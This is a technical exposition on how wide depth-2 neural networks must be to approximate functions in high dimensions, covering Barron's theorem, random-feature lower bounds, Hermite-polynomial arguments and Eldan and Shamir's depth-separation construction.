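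The guaranteed width also depends on the radius of the ball containing the inputs. Standard Gaussian inputs with $d=100$ lie at a distance of about 10 from the origin, so the guaranteed width is at least 100 times larger than on the unit ball for a target with the same Fourier moment.

### Approximation with a fixed basis

Polynomials, splines and Fourier series approximate a target by adding up functions that someone chose in advance. Only the coefficients depend on the target. Barron proved that all such methods suffer from the curse on the same class of functions. For any choice of $n$ basis functions, some $f$ with $C_f\le C$ has an $L_2$ error on the unit cube of at least

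$$\kappa\,\frac{C}{d}\,n^{-1/d},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $d$, $n$ or $C$. If the error falls only at this rate, halving it takes $2^d$ times as many basis functions.

The formula is of little use for an error of 0.1 in high dimensions. With the value of $\kappa$ that Barron guarantees, its lower bound on the error is below 0.001 for $d=100$ and $C=14$, however small $n$ is. The idea behind the proof gives a much stronger bound when applied directly to the waves $\cos 2\pi(x_{i}+x_j+x_k+x_l+x_m)$, one for each choice of five inputs out of 100. These 75,287,520 waves are mutually orthogonal on the cube, and each has Fourier moment $2\pi\sqrt5\approx14$ and $L_2$ norm 0.71.

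The span of $n$ basis functions has dimension at most $n$. If we rescale the waves to length 1 and project them onto this span, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most $n$. When $n$ is half the number of waves, the average squared length is at most ½, so at least one wave has at least half of its squared length outside the span. Any fixed set of 37 million functions therefore leaves some wave with an $L_2$ error of at least 0.5.

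A depth-2 network can approximate any one of these waves to within 0.1 everywhere on the cube with 36 ReLU neurons and a constant. All 36 neurons have the same direction, and their biases divide the approximation into 36 straight pieces. This small number of neurons is enough because their direction can depend on the target. Barron's lower bound also applies to random-feature networks, because their first-layer weights are drawn before the target is known and only the output weights are fitted.

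### The exact rate for ReLU networks

Barron's condition excludes some very simple targets. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) points out that a function with finite $C_f$ must be continuously differentiable, so $|x_1|$ has an infinite Fourier moment although two ReLU neurons compute it exactly. Later work therefore defines the class through the networks themselves, using ReLU neurons whose direction has length 1 and whose bias lies in a fixed interval. The variation norm of a function is the smallest $M$ for which sums of such neurons, with absolute output weights adding up to at most $M$, can approximate the function arbitrarily well. This norm is finite for $|x_1|$ and for every function with a finite second Fourier moment, in which $(1+\|\omega\|)^2$ replaces $\|\omega\|$.

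The sampling argument again gives an $L_2$ error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for this class, but independent draws are slightly wasteful because neurons with similar directions and biases have nearly the same output. If we divide the set of possible neurons into small cells and sample from each separately, only the variation within cells contributes to the error. The set has $d$ dimensions, $d-1$ for the direction and one for the bias, so $n$ cells have a diameter of order $n^{-1/d}$. The gain therefore shrinks as $d$ grows. Makovoz used this idea for sigmoids, and later work sharpened it for the ReLU.

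Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, settled the optimal exponent. For ReLU networks with bounded output weights, the worst-case $L_2$ error over functions with variation norm at most 1 falls like

$$n^{-\frac12-\frac{3}{2d}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For the activation $\max(0,z)^k$ the 3 becomes $2k+1$. Their lower bound comes from a large collection of nearly orthogonal functions inside the class, a refinement of a construction by Makovoz. They also found that the best fixed basis of $n$ functions has an error of order $n^{-3/(2d)}$ on the same class, so fixing the basis costs exactly the $\tfrac12$ in the exponent.

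| Inputs $d$ | Exponent, adapted neurons | Increase in $n$ that halves the error | Exponent, best fixed basis | Increase in $n$ that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 2 times | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.9 times | 0.15 | 102 times |
| 100 | 0.515 | 3.8 times | 0.015 | $1.2\times10^{20}$ times |

The dimension affects the exponent only through a term that improves the rate and shrinks toward zero as $d$ grows. With 100 inputs, the error of the best possible network falls at almost exactly the rate of plain sampling. The constants in these sharp rates may depend on $d$ in ways the theorem does not specify, whereas Barron's bound has an explicit constant. Barron's older, slower rate is therefore more useful for estimating the width needed for 100 inputs.

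Recent papers study other function classes and find small differences in the exponent. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Shallow ReLU Neural Networks on Critical Besov Classes*, studied functions whose irregularities are concentrated in a few places, such as corners and edges, again with a fixed limit on the output weights. For the ReLU and $L_2$ error, the sharp exponent lies between $\tfrac12+\tfrac{3}{2d}$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac{3}{2(d-1)}$, depending on how concentrated the irregularities are. At $d=100$ this range is 0.5150 to 0.5152. The $d-1$, which also appears in Maiorov's bound for sums of ridge functions, is the dimension of the sphere of directions.

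Liu, Mao and Xu proved in 2025, as Wang recounts, that adaptation is sometimes unnecessary. They spread the directions and biases evenly in advance and fitted only the output weights. For functions with $(d+3)/2$ square-integrable derivatives, this reaches the exponent $\tfrac12+\tfrac{3}{2d}$, the same as for adapted networks on the variation class. This is consistent with Barron's lower bound because the smoothness requirement is extreme. With 100 inputs, it means 51.5 derivatives (the definition allows fractional orders). If these derivatives must have total size at most 1, the five-input waves above belong to the class only when scaled down to a height below $10^{-40}$.

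### How large the Fourier moment can be

Barron's theorem can move the curse from the width into the constant, as Barron himself pointed out. The Fourier moment is an integral over $d$ dimensions and can easily be exponentially large in $d$, in which case the guaranteed width is exponential too. Ordinary smoothness does little to prevent this. Barron showed that a function with $\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2$ continuous derivatives has a finite moment on any ball, but with 100 inputs this condition requires 52 derivatives, and the resulting bound on the moment involves a sum over exponentially many partial derivatives.

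Radial functions are a typical case. In polar coordinates the integral for $C_f$ contains the factor $\rho^d$, where $\rho$ is the length of the frequency, so $C_f$ becomes very large if the Fourier transform decays slowly. The Gaussian avoids this problem because its transform decays so fast. Barron observed that radial functions become much easier to approximate if the network also receives the squares $x_1^2,\dots,x_d^2$ as inputs. The function then varies along a single direction in the enlarged input space, and the integral for $C_f$ becomes one-dimensional. A depth-3 network can make this change of variables itself by computing approximate squares in its first hidden layer.

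A large moment does not prove that a function is hard to approximate, because the theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, so lower bounds for particular functions need other arguments. Besides $|x_1|$, another example is the majority function on binary inputs, which outputs 1 when at least half of the inputs are 1. A single threshold neuron computes it, but Siu and Bruck showed that the sum of the absolute values of its Fourier coefficients grows faster than any polynomial in $d$.

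Most functions with moderate moments have some simple structure. The moment of a ridge function does not depend on $d$. The moment of a sum is at most the sum of the moments, so a sum of a few hundred ridge functions also avoids the curse. For binary inputs, Barron bounded the moment by $\pi Td$ for a decision tree with $T$ nodes and by $2\pi d(d+1)$ for comparing two $d$-bit integers. Barron argued that functions in engineering and science are often built in such ways. That is a plausible reason to care about the class, but it is not evidence that the functions networks learn in practice have small moments.

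The restriction remains when the theory is extended to other activations. *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) defines similar classes for activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, with a tunable penalty on the inner weights. The faster the penalty grows, the more bounded derivatives every function in the class must have.

### Counting bits instead of neurons

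Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, counted the bits needed for approximation rather than the parameters, because a few weights can store the target function in their digits, as in Pinkus and Maiorov's construction.

The comparison uses metric entropy, the smallest worst-case error that any scheme can achieve when it describes each function in a class with $m$ bits. For functions with $r$ square-integrable derivatives, this error is of order $m^{-r/d}$, the same rate as in the bump-counting argument. For functions with variation norm at most 1, it is of order $m^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$. Polynomials achieve the first rate and depth-2 ReLU networks achieve the second, both up to a logarithmic factor in the number of bits.

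The two limits coincide when $r=(d+3)/2$. By this measure, the variation class with 100 inputs is as small as a class of functions with 51.5 derivatives. Mao and Xu conclude that the dimension-free rate comes from the small size of the target class, not from any special advantage of neural networks.

The same numbers make precise the claim that most Lipschitz functions lie outside Barron's class. Up to constants, the functions of 100 inputs with Lipschitz constant at most 1 include about $2^{\varepsilon^{-100}}$ that are at least $\varepsilon$ apart in $L_2$ distance, while the functions with variation norm at most 1 include only about $2^{\varepsilon^{-1.94}}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the fraction of these Lipschitz functions that can lie within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of the variation class goes to zero. The same holds for any other fixed bound on the variation norm.

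Mao and Xu are right about functions in general, but their comparison pairs each method with a class of functions it approximates well, polynomials with functions that have 51.5 derivatives and networks with functions that have a small variation norm. On the variation class, Siegel and Xu's result for fixed bases implies that polynomials in 100 variables need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-67}$ coefficients, each taking at least one bit. Depth-2 networks need about $\varepsilon^{-1.94}$ bits, up to logarithms. Networks with adapted neurons therefore have a large advantage over every fixed basis on this class, in bits as well as in neurons.

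Methods with the same convergence exponent can also need very different numbers of terms to reach that rate. Barron noted in 1993 that classical expansions match the network rate on functions with about $d/2$ derivatives, but only with exponentially many terms in $d$. For example, a polynomial of degree 1 in each of 100 variables has $2^{100}$ coefficients.

Yarotsky's very deep ReLU networks also look less efficient when bits are counted. In Mao and Xu's analysis, each of the $W$ weights needs around $W^2$ bits, so the error falls only like $m^{-2r/(3d)}$ in the total number of bits $m$. This is slower than for polynomials, though they add that a more careful construction might do better. On the variation class, the entropy limit applies to networks of every depth, and depth-2 networks come within a logarithmic factor of it, so a second hidden layer cannot improve the rate in bits by more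 than this factor.

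## How the Gaussian measure changes the width needed

Barron's theorem does not give the width needed to approximate a general Lipschitz function, because most functions with a given Lipschitz constant lie outside Barron's class. For $L_2$ error under the Gaussian measure, the required width depends mainly on the ratio $L/\varepsilon$ of the Lipschitz constant to the accuracy. If this ratio stays fixed as the input dimension $d$ grows, a width polynomial in $d$ is enough for every such function, because a Lipschitz function is close, on average, to a polynomial whose degree does not depend on $d$.

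### Hermite polynomials

The Hermite polynomials of one variable begin

$$h_0=1,\qquad h_1=t,\qquad h_2=t^2-1,\qquad h_3=t^3-3t,$$

and $h_n$ has degree $n$. When $t$ is a standard normal variable, the product $h_mh_n$ averages to zero if $m\ne n$ and to $n!$ if $m=n$. Dividing $h_n$ by $\sqrt{n!}$ therefore gives a set of orthogonal functions of length 1.

With $d$ inputs, the corresponding functions are products, one factor per input:

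$$H_\alpha(x)=\prod_{i=1}^d\frac{h_{\alpha_i}(x_i)}{\sqrt{\alpha_i!}}.$$

The list $\alpha=(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_d)$ gives the degree of $H_\alpha$ in each input, and the Hermite degree is the total $|\alpha|=\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_d$. For instance, $(x_1^2-1)\,x_3/\sqrt2$ has degree 3. Every function with a finite mean square has an expansion $f=\sum_\alpha c_\alpha H_\alpha$ with coefficients $c_\alpha=\mathbb E[f(x)H_\alpha(x)]$, and its mean square is $\sum_\alpha c_\alpha^2$. The squared mass of $f$ at degree $n$ is the sum of $c_\alpha^2$ over all terms of that degree. For example, $\|x\|^2=d+\sum_i(x_i^2-1)$ has squared mass $d^2$ at degree 0, which is the square of its mean, and $2d$ at degree 2, which is its variance.

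Rotating the inputs changes the individual coefficients, but Bortolotto and colleagues prove that it moves no mass between degrees. The degree measures how fast a function varies, regardless of direction. The wave $\sin(\omega x_1)$ has squared mass $e^{-\omega^2}\omega^{2n}/n!$ at each odd degree $n$ and none at even degrees. For $\omega=1$, 85% of the mass is at degree 1. For $\omega=10$, nearly all of it is between degrees 70 and 130.

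### Lipschitz functions have little mass at high degrees

Differentiating a Hermite polynomial gives a multiple of the one below it, $h_n'=n\,h_{n-1}$. After the rescaling to length 1, the derivative of $H_\alpha$ with respect to $x_i$ is $\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ times another function from the same orthogonal set, so

$$\mathbb E\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2=\sum_\alpha\alpha_i\,c_\alpha^2,\qquad\text{and summing over }i,\qquad \mathbb E\|\nabla f\|^2=\sum_\alpha|\alpha|\,c_\alpha^2 .$$

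If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, its gradient has norm at most $L$, so the last sum is at most $L^2$. Every term above degree $D$ is multiplied by a factor larger than $D$ in that sum, so the squared mass above degree $D$ is at most $L^2/D$. Cutting off the expansion at degree $D=L^2/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on the dimension, therefore leaves an $L_2$ error of at most $\varepsilon$.

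This is a standard fact. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) gives the slightly sharper bound $L^2/(D+1)$ and learns Lipschitz functions from data by estimating the coefficients of the expansion up to a chosen degree. The bound is close to the best possible. The wave $(L/\omega)\sin(\omega x_1)$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, and if $\omega^2=D$, about half of its mass, roughly $L^2/(4D)$, lies above degree $D$.

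The dimension returns when one counts the polynomials. There are $\binom{d+D}{D}$ functions $H_\alpha$ of degree at most $D$. For $L=1$, the rule $D=1/\varepsilon^2$ gives:

| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Degree $D$ | Polynomials, $d=100$ | Polynomials, $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2 | 5,151 | 501,501 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.6 million | 42 billion |
| 0.33 | 9 | $4.3\times10^{12}$ | $2.9\times10^{21}$ |
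| 0.2 | 25 | $1.3\times10^{26}$ | $8.9\times10^{49}$ |
| 0.1 | 100 | $9\times10^{58}$ | $1.4\times10^{144}$ |

At a fixed accuracy, the count grows like $d^D$, polynomially in $d$. At accuracy 0.5, going from 100 inputs to 1,000 multiplies the count by about 9,000. At accuracy 0.1, the exponent $D$ is 100, so the growth is still polynomial but impractically fast.

Setting $D=0$ in the sharper bound shows that the constant function equal to the mean of $f$, which needs no neurons, has an $L_2$ error of at most $L$. An accuracy of 0.5 for $L=1$ therefore only halves the error bound for a constant. The sharper bound also lowers the degree needed by one, so accuracy 0.5 takes degree 3 and 176,851 polynomials with 100 inputs.

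### From polynomials to ridge functions

A product such as $x_1x_2$ is not a ridge function, but it is a combination of two:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\Big[h_2\Big(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)-h_2\Big(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big].$$

The same holds at every degree. Bortolotto and colleagues prove that the functions $h_n(\langle v,x\rangle)$, with $v$ ranging over all directions, span the whole space of degree-$n$ terms. The part of $f$ up to degree $D$ is therefore a sum of at most $\binom{d+D}{D}$ ridge polynomials. Taking $D=4$, about 4.6 million ridge functions are enough to come within 0.5 of any function of 100 Gaussian inputs with Lipschitz constant 1.

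A ReLU network needs several neurons along each direction to approximate a polynomial. The number depends on the size of the coefficients, which can be large because terms in different directions may nearly cancel. Bounding the coefficients takes more work, and the most complete analysis is for inputs distributed uniformly on a cube rather than Gaussian inputs.

### Matching bounds for random features on the cube

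Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, asked how many neurons a random-feature network needs to approximate functions with Lipschitz constant $L$ on the cube $[-1,1]^d$, to within $L_2$ error $\varepsilon$. The distribution that generates the first-layer weights and biases may depend on $L$, $\varepsilon$ and $d$, but not on the target. Nothing limits the size of the output weights. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, the smallest sufficient width is

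$$\exp\left(\min\left\{\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\Big(\frac{d\varepsilon^2}{L^2}+2\Big),\;\; d\log\Big(\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2d}+2\Big)\right\}\right).$$

The two expressions cross where $L/\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt d$, and the width there is exponential in $d$. When $L/\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt d$, the first expression is smaller, and for a fixed ratio $L/\varepsilon$ the width is a power of $d$. When $L/\varepsilon$ is above $\sqrt d$, the second is smaller, and for a fixed $d$ the width is a power of $L/\varepsilon$.

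The formula estimates the number $Q_{k,d}$ of points with integer coordinates inside a ball of radius $k$ in $d$ dimensions, where $k$ is proportional to $L/\varepsilon$. Each point $K$ corresponds to a wave $\sqrt2\sin(\pi\langle K,x\rangle)$ or $\sqrt2\cos(\pi\langle K,x\rangle)$, and these waves, together with the constant 1, are orthonormal on the cube. A point in this ball has at most $k^2$ nonzero coordinates, so when $k$ is small compared with $\sqrt d$, each wave depends on only a few of the inputs, and counting the points amounts to counting the ways to choose those inputs. When $k$ is large, the count is close to the volume of the ball.

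The upper bound has three steps. The first repeats the low-degree argument with waves in place of Hermite polynomials. If $f$ takes the same values on opposite faces of the cube, then

$$\sum_K\pi^2\|K\|^2c_K^2\le L^2,$$

so the waves with $\|K\|>k$ hold at most $L^2/(\pi k)^2$ of the squared mass. A function as simple as $x_1$ violates the condition on opposite faces, and differentiating its wave expansion term by term gives the wrong derivative. Hsu and colleagues get around this by shrinking the function onto the smaller cube $[0,1]^d$ and reflecting it into the rest, which makes it match at the faces.

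The next step is to write every wave as an average over random ReLU neurons. A smooth function of one variable is a mixture of ReLUs whose density at each kink is the function's second derivative there, plus a few extra ReLUs that fix the value and slope at the left end. Each wave varies along one direction, so it is such a mixture along that direction. Each neuron's weight vector is the direction of a random point $K$ in the ball, and its bias is uniform on an interval of length $4\sqrt d$. Different targets use the same neurons with different output weights.

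The last step replaces the average with a finite sample, as in Barron's proof. Barron could draw neurons from a distribution suited to the target, which is why the dimension dropped out of his bound. Here the probability of drawing a given direction may be as low as $1/Q_{k,d}$, so the sampled neurons need large weights, and the sample size must be proportional to $Q_{k,d}^2$. The final width bound is of order $(L/\varepsilon)^6d^2Q_{k,d}^2$ with $k=2L/\varepsilon$.

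### Orthogonal functions and the lower bound

To prove the lower bound, Hsu and colleagues generalise the projection argument that Barron used for fixed bases. For any $N$ orthogonal functions of length 1 and any $r$ features, the average squared distance from the functions to the nearest linear combination of the features is at least $1-r/N$, however large the output weights are. Since this holds for every draw of random features, it also holds on average over draws, so at least one of the $N$ functions has an expected squared distance of at least $1-r/N$.

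The waves with $\|K\|\le k$ give $N=Q_{k,d}$ such functions, each with Lipschitz constant at most $\sqrt2\pi k$. If we multiply them by $4\varepsilon$ and choose $k=L/(18\varepsilon)$, their Lipschitz constants stay below $L$, and the theorem follows with a lower bound of $Q_{k,d}/4$.

The argument applies to any features that do not depend on the target, so each feature can be a whole deep network with random weights. It also covers kernel methods, which learn from $n$ examples by combining $n$ functions, one for each example. In a talk on the paper, Hsu (2021) illustrates this with the $2^d$ parity functions on inputs of $\pm1$, each the product of a subset of the inputs. These functions are orthogonal, so a kernel method needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)2^d$ examples to guarantee a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on every parity, even if it chooses its examples. Other algorithms that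 choose their examples learn parities in polynomial time.

The projection argument shows that a hard wave exists without saying which one it is. If the distribution of the weights treats all inputs alike, however, then every wave built from $\ell$ of the inputs is equally hard, and one can simply name the first. Hsu and colleagues conclude that

$$4\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,\sin\big(\pi(x_1+\dots+x_\ell)\big)$$

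needs at least $\tfrac14\binom d\ell$ random features, where $\ell$ is the smaller of $d/2$ and $L^2/(32\pi^2\varepsilon^2)$, rounded to a whole number. With 100 inputs, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.025$, this allows $\ell=5$ and gives 18.8 million random features. A network with trained first-layer weights needs at most 36 ReLU neurons, because the function is one of the five-input waves from the discussion of fixed bases, rescaled.

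The two bounds match only up to a constant factor in the exponent, and that factor matters at realistic sizes. For $d=100$ and $L/\varepsilon=10$, the radius in the lower bound is 0.56, so the origin is the only integer point in the ball and the bound is vacuous. Applying the projection argument directly gives a better bound. The 20,001 waves with $\|K\|^2\le2$ can each have height $0.2$ without exceeding $L=1$, and any fixed set of 10,000 features approximates at least one of them with error greater than 0.1.

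The upper bound is looser still. At $L/\varepsilon=2$ and $d=100$, the factor $Q_{k,d}^2$ alone exceeds $10^{45}$. Yet an expansion in cosines shows that every function on the cube with Lipschitz constant $L$ is within $0.46L$ of some linear function plus a constant. That is below the allowed error of $\varepsilon=0.5L$, and two ReLU neurons can compute a linear function. The theorem determines how the width grows with $d$ and $L/\varepsilon$, but its bounds are too loose to estimate the width itself.

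### Trained first layers and Gaussian inputs

The upper bound carries over to ordinary depth-2 networks. These include networks with random first-layer weights, so training the first layer can only reduce the width needed. The lower bound does not carry over, because its hard functions are single waves. Each wave is a ridge function, which is the easiest kind of target for a network whose first-layer directions are trained.

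For trained networks, a width polynomial in $d$ therefore suffices at any fixed $L/\varepsilon$. This is compatible with Maiorov's exponential rate for sums of ridge functions, which holds only when the error is below a threshold that may depend on $d$. The polynomial bound also means that no family of 1-Lipschitz functions can separate depth 2 from depth 3 on the cube at a fixed $L_2$ error, a possibility that Safran, Eldan and Shamir had raised in 2019.

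In an appendix, Hsu and colleagues sketch the same results for Gaussian inputs. The first step is easier than on the cube because there are no faces to match, and the low-degree Hermite argument applies directly. Turning the polynomials into neurons is harder because the products $H_\alpha$ are not ridge functions. They report that random-feature networks of width roughly

$$(dL/\varepsilon)^{O(L^2/\varepsilon^2)}$$

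are enough, and that a different construction, which covers the region with small Gaussian bumps, gives $(dL/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ when $L/\varepsilon$ is large. They omit the details of both arguments.

Their lower bound for Gaussian inputs again uses waves, now of the form $\sin(\omega\langle v,x\rangle)$ with many different directions $v$. These are not exactly orthogonal. If two unit directions have inner product $\rho$, the average of the product of their waves is

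$$\tfrac12\big(e^{-\omega^2(1-\rho)}-e^{-\omega^2(1+\rho)}\big).$$

In $d$ dimensions one can choose exponentially many directions whose pairwise inner products all lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and the average is then at most $\tfrac12e^{-\omega^2/2}$. Hsu and colleagues show that the projection argument still works with correlations this small, and that it gives a lower bound close to the upper bound.

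Under the Gaussian measure, depth-2 networks can need width exponential in $d$ only if $L/\varepsilon$ grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, because the upper bound on the width is $(dL/\varepsilon)^{O(L^2/\varepsilon^2)}$. The target of Bortolotto and colleagues has slopes proportional to $d$, far above that threshold.

### A single neuron as the target

Random features can fail badly on a target that a trained network can represent with one neuron. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, began with the simplest case, a linear function $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ of Gaussian inputs with $\|w^*\|=1$. A random-feature network can only combine the random directions it has drawn. If there are $d/2$ or fewer, the mean squared error is at least $\tfrac14$ with overwhelming probability, whatever the output weights.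 The width needed here is still modest, since $d$ directions are enough.

Their main theorem replaces the linear function with a ReLU neuron $\sigma(\langle w^*,x\rangle+b^*)$ where $\|w^*\|=d^3$ and $|b^*|\le6d^4+1$. Suppose $r$ random features with output weights $u_i$ approximate this neuron with a mean squared error of at most $1/50$. Then

$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i|\ge\frac{1}{200\,d^4}\,e^{cd}$$

for some constant $c>0$, so either the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential. The features can be almost anything, including the outputs of deep random networks. If they depend on $x$ only through random projections, the theorem holds for every $w^*$ of the stated length, and otherwise for at least one.

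The proof uses a triangular wave $\psi$ that oscillates between $-1$ and $1$ and consists of about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons. For a random vector $w$ of length $d$, the function $\psi(\langle w,x\rangle)$ is almost uncorrelated with any function fixed in advance, and the average squared correlation is exponentially small in $d$. A combination of features with moderate weights is therefore also almost uncorrelated with the wave, so it cannot approximate it. If the features could approximate every ReLU neuron very accurately, they could approximate the wave by adding up its neurons, so there must be at least one neuron they cannot approximate that accurately.

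The proof requires each of the $6d^2$ neurons to have a small error because the errors can add up, which explains the extreme parameters. With 100 inputs, the neuron has a slope of one million and the permitted error is 0.14. Dividing the neuron by one million gives a slope of 1 and an error of $1.4\times10^{-7}$. The degree $L^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the Hermite argument is then $5\times10^{13}$, which is far too large for a useful upper bound, so the two results do not conflict. Yehudai and Shamir note that the slope can be smaller if the permitted error shrinks with it, but the ratio of slope to error remains of order $d^3$. Hsu and colleagues sketch an argument that polynomially many random features are enough for a neuron with slope 1 and a fixed accuracy.

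Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the limit on the output weights was unnecessary. *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) proved this by extending the projection argument to nearly orthogonal functions. If a class contains $t$ functions of norm 1 whose pairwise correlations are at most $1/(2t)$, then approximating the whole class to a small constant error takes at least a fixed fraction of $t$ random features. Triangular waves in exponentially many directions meet this condition, so approximating ReLU neurons of comparable size takes exponentially many features, whatever the output weights.

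The result matters for the theory of training because several proofs that gradient descent works on very wide networks assume that the first-layer weights barely move, which reduces the network to random features. These proofs therefore cannot explain even why gradient descent easily learns a single ReLU neuron from Gaussian inputs.

### Uniform error and rare inputs

The polynomial bounds all fail for uniform error. Suppose the cube $[-1,1]^{100}$ is divided into $2^{100}$ cells of side 1, and each cell contains a cone of height ½ and slope 1, pointing up or down. For every choice of directions, the sum of the cones has Lipschitz constant 1. By the counting argument for bumps, an architecture with 32-bit parameters that can approximate all of these sums with uniform error below ½ needs at least $4\times10^{28}$ parameters, at any depth. The $L_2$ norm of each sum is only about $10^{-37}$,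 so a network that outputs zero has almost no error on average.

For uniform error, Hsu's talk lists upper bounds by Bach and by Ji, Telgarsky and Xian of $(L/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ on the width, which is exponential in $d$ even when $L/\varepsilon$ is a constant. The known upper bounds can be large even for low-degree polynomials. Yehudai and Shamir show that random neurons with a smooth activation can approximate polynomials of degree $k$ uniformly on the unit ball, but the width in their proof is at least $(12d)^{4k^2}$. For degree 4 and 100 inputs, that is more than $10^{197}$.

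An $L_2$ error of 0.5, by contrast, allows a network to be wrong by 5 on one input in a hundred, or by 50 on one in ten thousand. For a standard Gaussian $x$ in 100 dimensions, the constant 10 approximates $\|x\|$ with an $L_2$ error of about 0.7 but is wrong by 10 at the origin. A network that is exact elsewhere could even be wrong by 500 everywhere within distance 5 of the origin and still have an $L_2$ error below 0.5, because almost all inputs lie in a thin shell much farther out.

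The low-degree approximation is also unreliable outside the shell. A Lipschitz function grows at most linearly with distance from the origin, but the leading terms of a degree-4 polynomial grow by a factor of 16 when the distance doubles. The bound on the $L_2$ error therefore does not control the network's output on inputs twice as long as the Gaussian ones.

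## Single functions that need exponential width at depth two

Under the Gaussian measure and on the cube, a width polynomial in $d$ is enough whenever the ratio of Lipschitz constant to accuracy stays fixed. A single function that needs exponential width at a fixed accuracy under these distributions must therefore have a Lipschitz constant that grows with $d$. It must also vary quickly in many directions at once. The parity function on $d$ binary inputs, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so changing any one input flips the output. Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute it. But as Eldan and Shamir note, a depth-2 network can compute it with $d+1$ threshold neurons, because parity depends only on the sum $x_1+\dots+x_d$ and all the neurons can share one direction.

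### Radial functions at depth 3

Radial functions are natural candidates because they are the same in every direction. The first hidden layer of a depth-3 network approximates the one-variable functions $x_1^2,\dots,x_d^2$. Their sum is $\|x\|^2$, and the second hidden layer approximates the one-variable function that maps $\|x\|^2$ to the target's value.

Suppose the target $f(\|x\|)$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and is zero unless $r\le\|x\|\le R$, with $r\ge1$. Eldan and Shamir prove that a depth-3 network of width

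$$\frac{2c_\sigma d^2R^2L}{\sqrt r\,\delta}+1$$

has uniform error at most $\delta$ on all of $\mathbb R^d$. The constant $c_\sigma$ depends on the activation function, and it exists for ReLUs, sigmoids and thresholds. To make the bound hold everywhere, they approximate $\min(x_i^2,R^2)$ instead of $x_i^2$. Within distance $R$ of the origin the sum is still exactly $\|x\|^2$. Farther out it is at least $R^2$, where the target is zero anyway. The width grows only in proportion to $L$, so a radial function whose steepness is a power of $d$ needs only polynomial width at depth 3.

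A depth-2 network has to build the same function from ridge functions. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) compares this with approximating a sphere by a polytope, which generally takes exponentially many flat faces. The comparison is not a proof, and some radial functions are easy to approximate, such as $\|x\|$ under the Gaussian measure. To prove an exponential lower bound, one must find a radial function that needs exponential width whatever the network's directions and weights.

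### Eldan and Shamir's tubes

Eldan and Shamir choose the input distribution to suit the Fourier transform. If its density is $\varphi^2$, then the mean squared error between a network $f$ and a target $g$ is

$$\int (f-g)^2\varphi^2\,dx=\|f\varphi-g\varphi\|^2=\|\widehat{f\varphi}-\widehat{g\varphi}\|^2 ,$$

because the Fourier transform preserves distances. They take $\varphi$ to be the Fourier transform of the function that equals 1 on a ball of volume 1 around the origin and 0 elsewhere. The ball's radius $R_d$ lies between $\sqrt d/5$ and $\sqrt d/2$. Since the ball has volume 1, the density $\varphi^2$ integrates to 1.

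A ridge function $g(\langle v,x\rangle)$ contains only waves that travel along $v$, so its Fourier transform lies on the line through the origin in that direction. Multiplying the function by $\varphi$ spreads each point of its transform over a ball of radius $R_d$, which thickens the line into a tube of that radius. After multiplication by $\varphi$, the transform of a depth-2 network of width $k$ is therefore zero outside a union of $k$ tubes. This holds for any weights and any activation function that grows no faster than a power of its input, even if the activation differs from neuron to neuron or depends on the target. A ReLU has no Fourier transform in the ordinary sense, so the full proof uses generalised functions called tempered distributions. The argument also covers the activation that Maiorov and Pinkus designed to store answers in its graph.

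In high dimensions, each tube covers only a tiny fraction of a large sphere. A point on the sphere of radius $2R_d$ lies in a given tube only if it is within 30 degrees of the tube's axis. With 100 inputs, the tube covers about $1.5\times10^{-31}$ of this sphere, and the fraction is smaller on larger spheres. If the tubes together cover a fraction $h$ of every sphere beyond some radius, then beyond that radius a function that is zero outside the tubes can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt h$ with a radial function. A network with 100 inputs needs about $7\times10^{28}$ neurons to raise this limit to 0.1.

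A depth-2 network of less than exponential width therefore misses almost all of a radial target's Fourier mass at frequencies above $2R_d$. The remaining step is to find a radial target with a fixed fraction of its total mass at those frequencies.

### A target made of signed shells

The target is defined on about $\gamma d^2$ thin spherical shells, which together fill the region between radius $\alpha\sqrt d$ and radius $2\alpha\sqrt d$. Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are large constants that Eldan and Shamir do not compute. The target is zero on shells where $\varphi$ comes too close to zero, and $+1$ or $-1$ on each of the others. Each shell has a thickness of order $d^{-3/2}$. Because the shells are so thin, at least half of the squared mass of a single shell's Fourier transform lies beyond radius $2R_d$. At least a quarter still does after weighting by $\varphi$, which is almost constant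 on each shell where the target is nonzero.

If every shell had the same sign, neighbouring shells would merge into one thick shell and lose much of their high-frequency mass. Choosing the signs at random avoids this. The cross terms between different shells average to zero, so the expected high-frequency mass of the sum equals the sum of the separate masses. At least one choice of signs must therefore give at least this much mass. The proof does not show which one, so the target function is explicit except for its signs.

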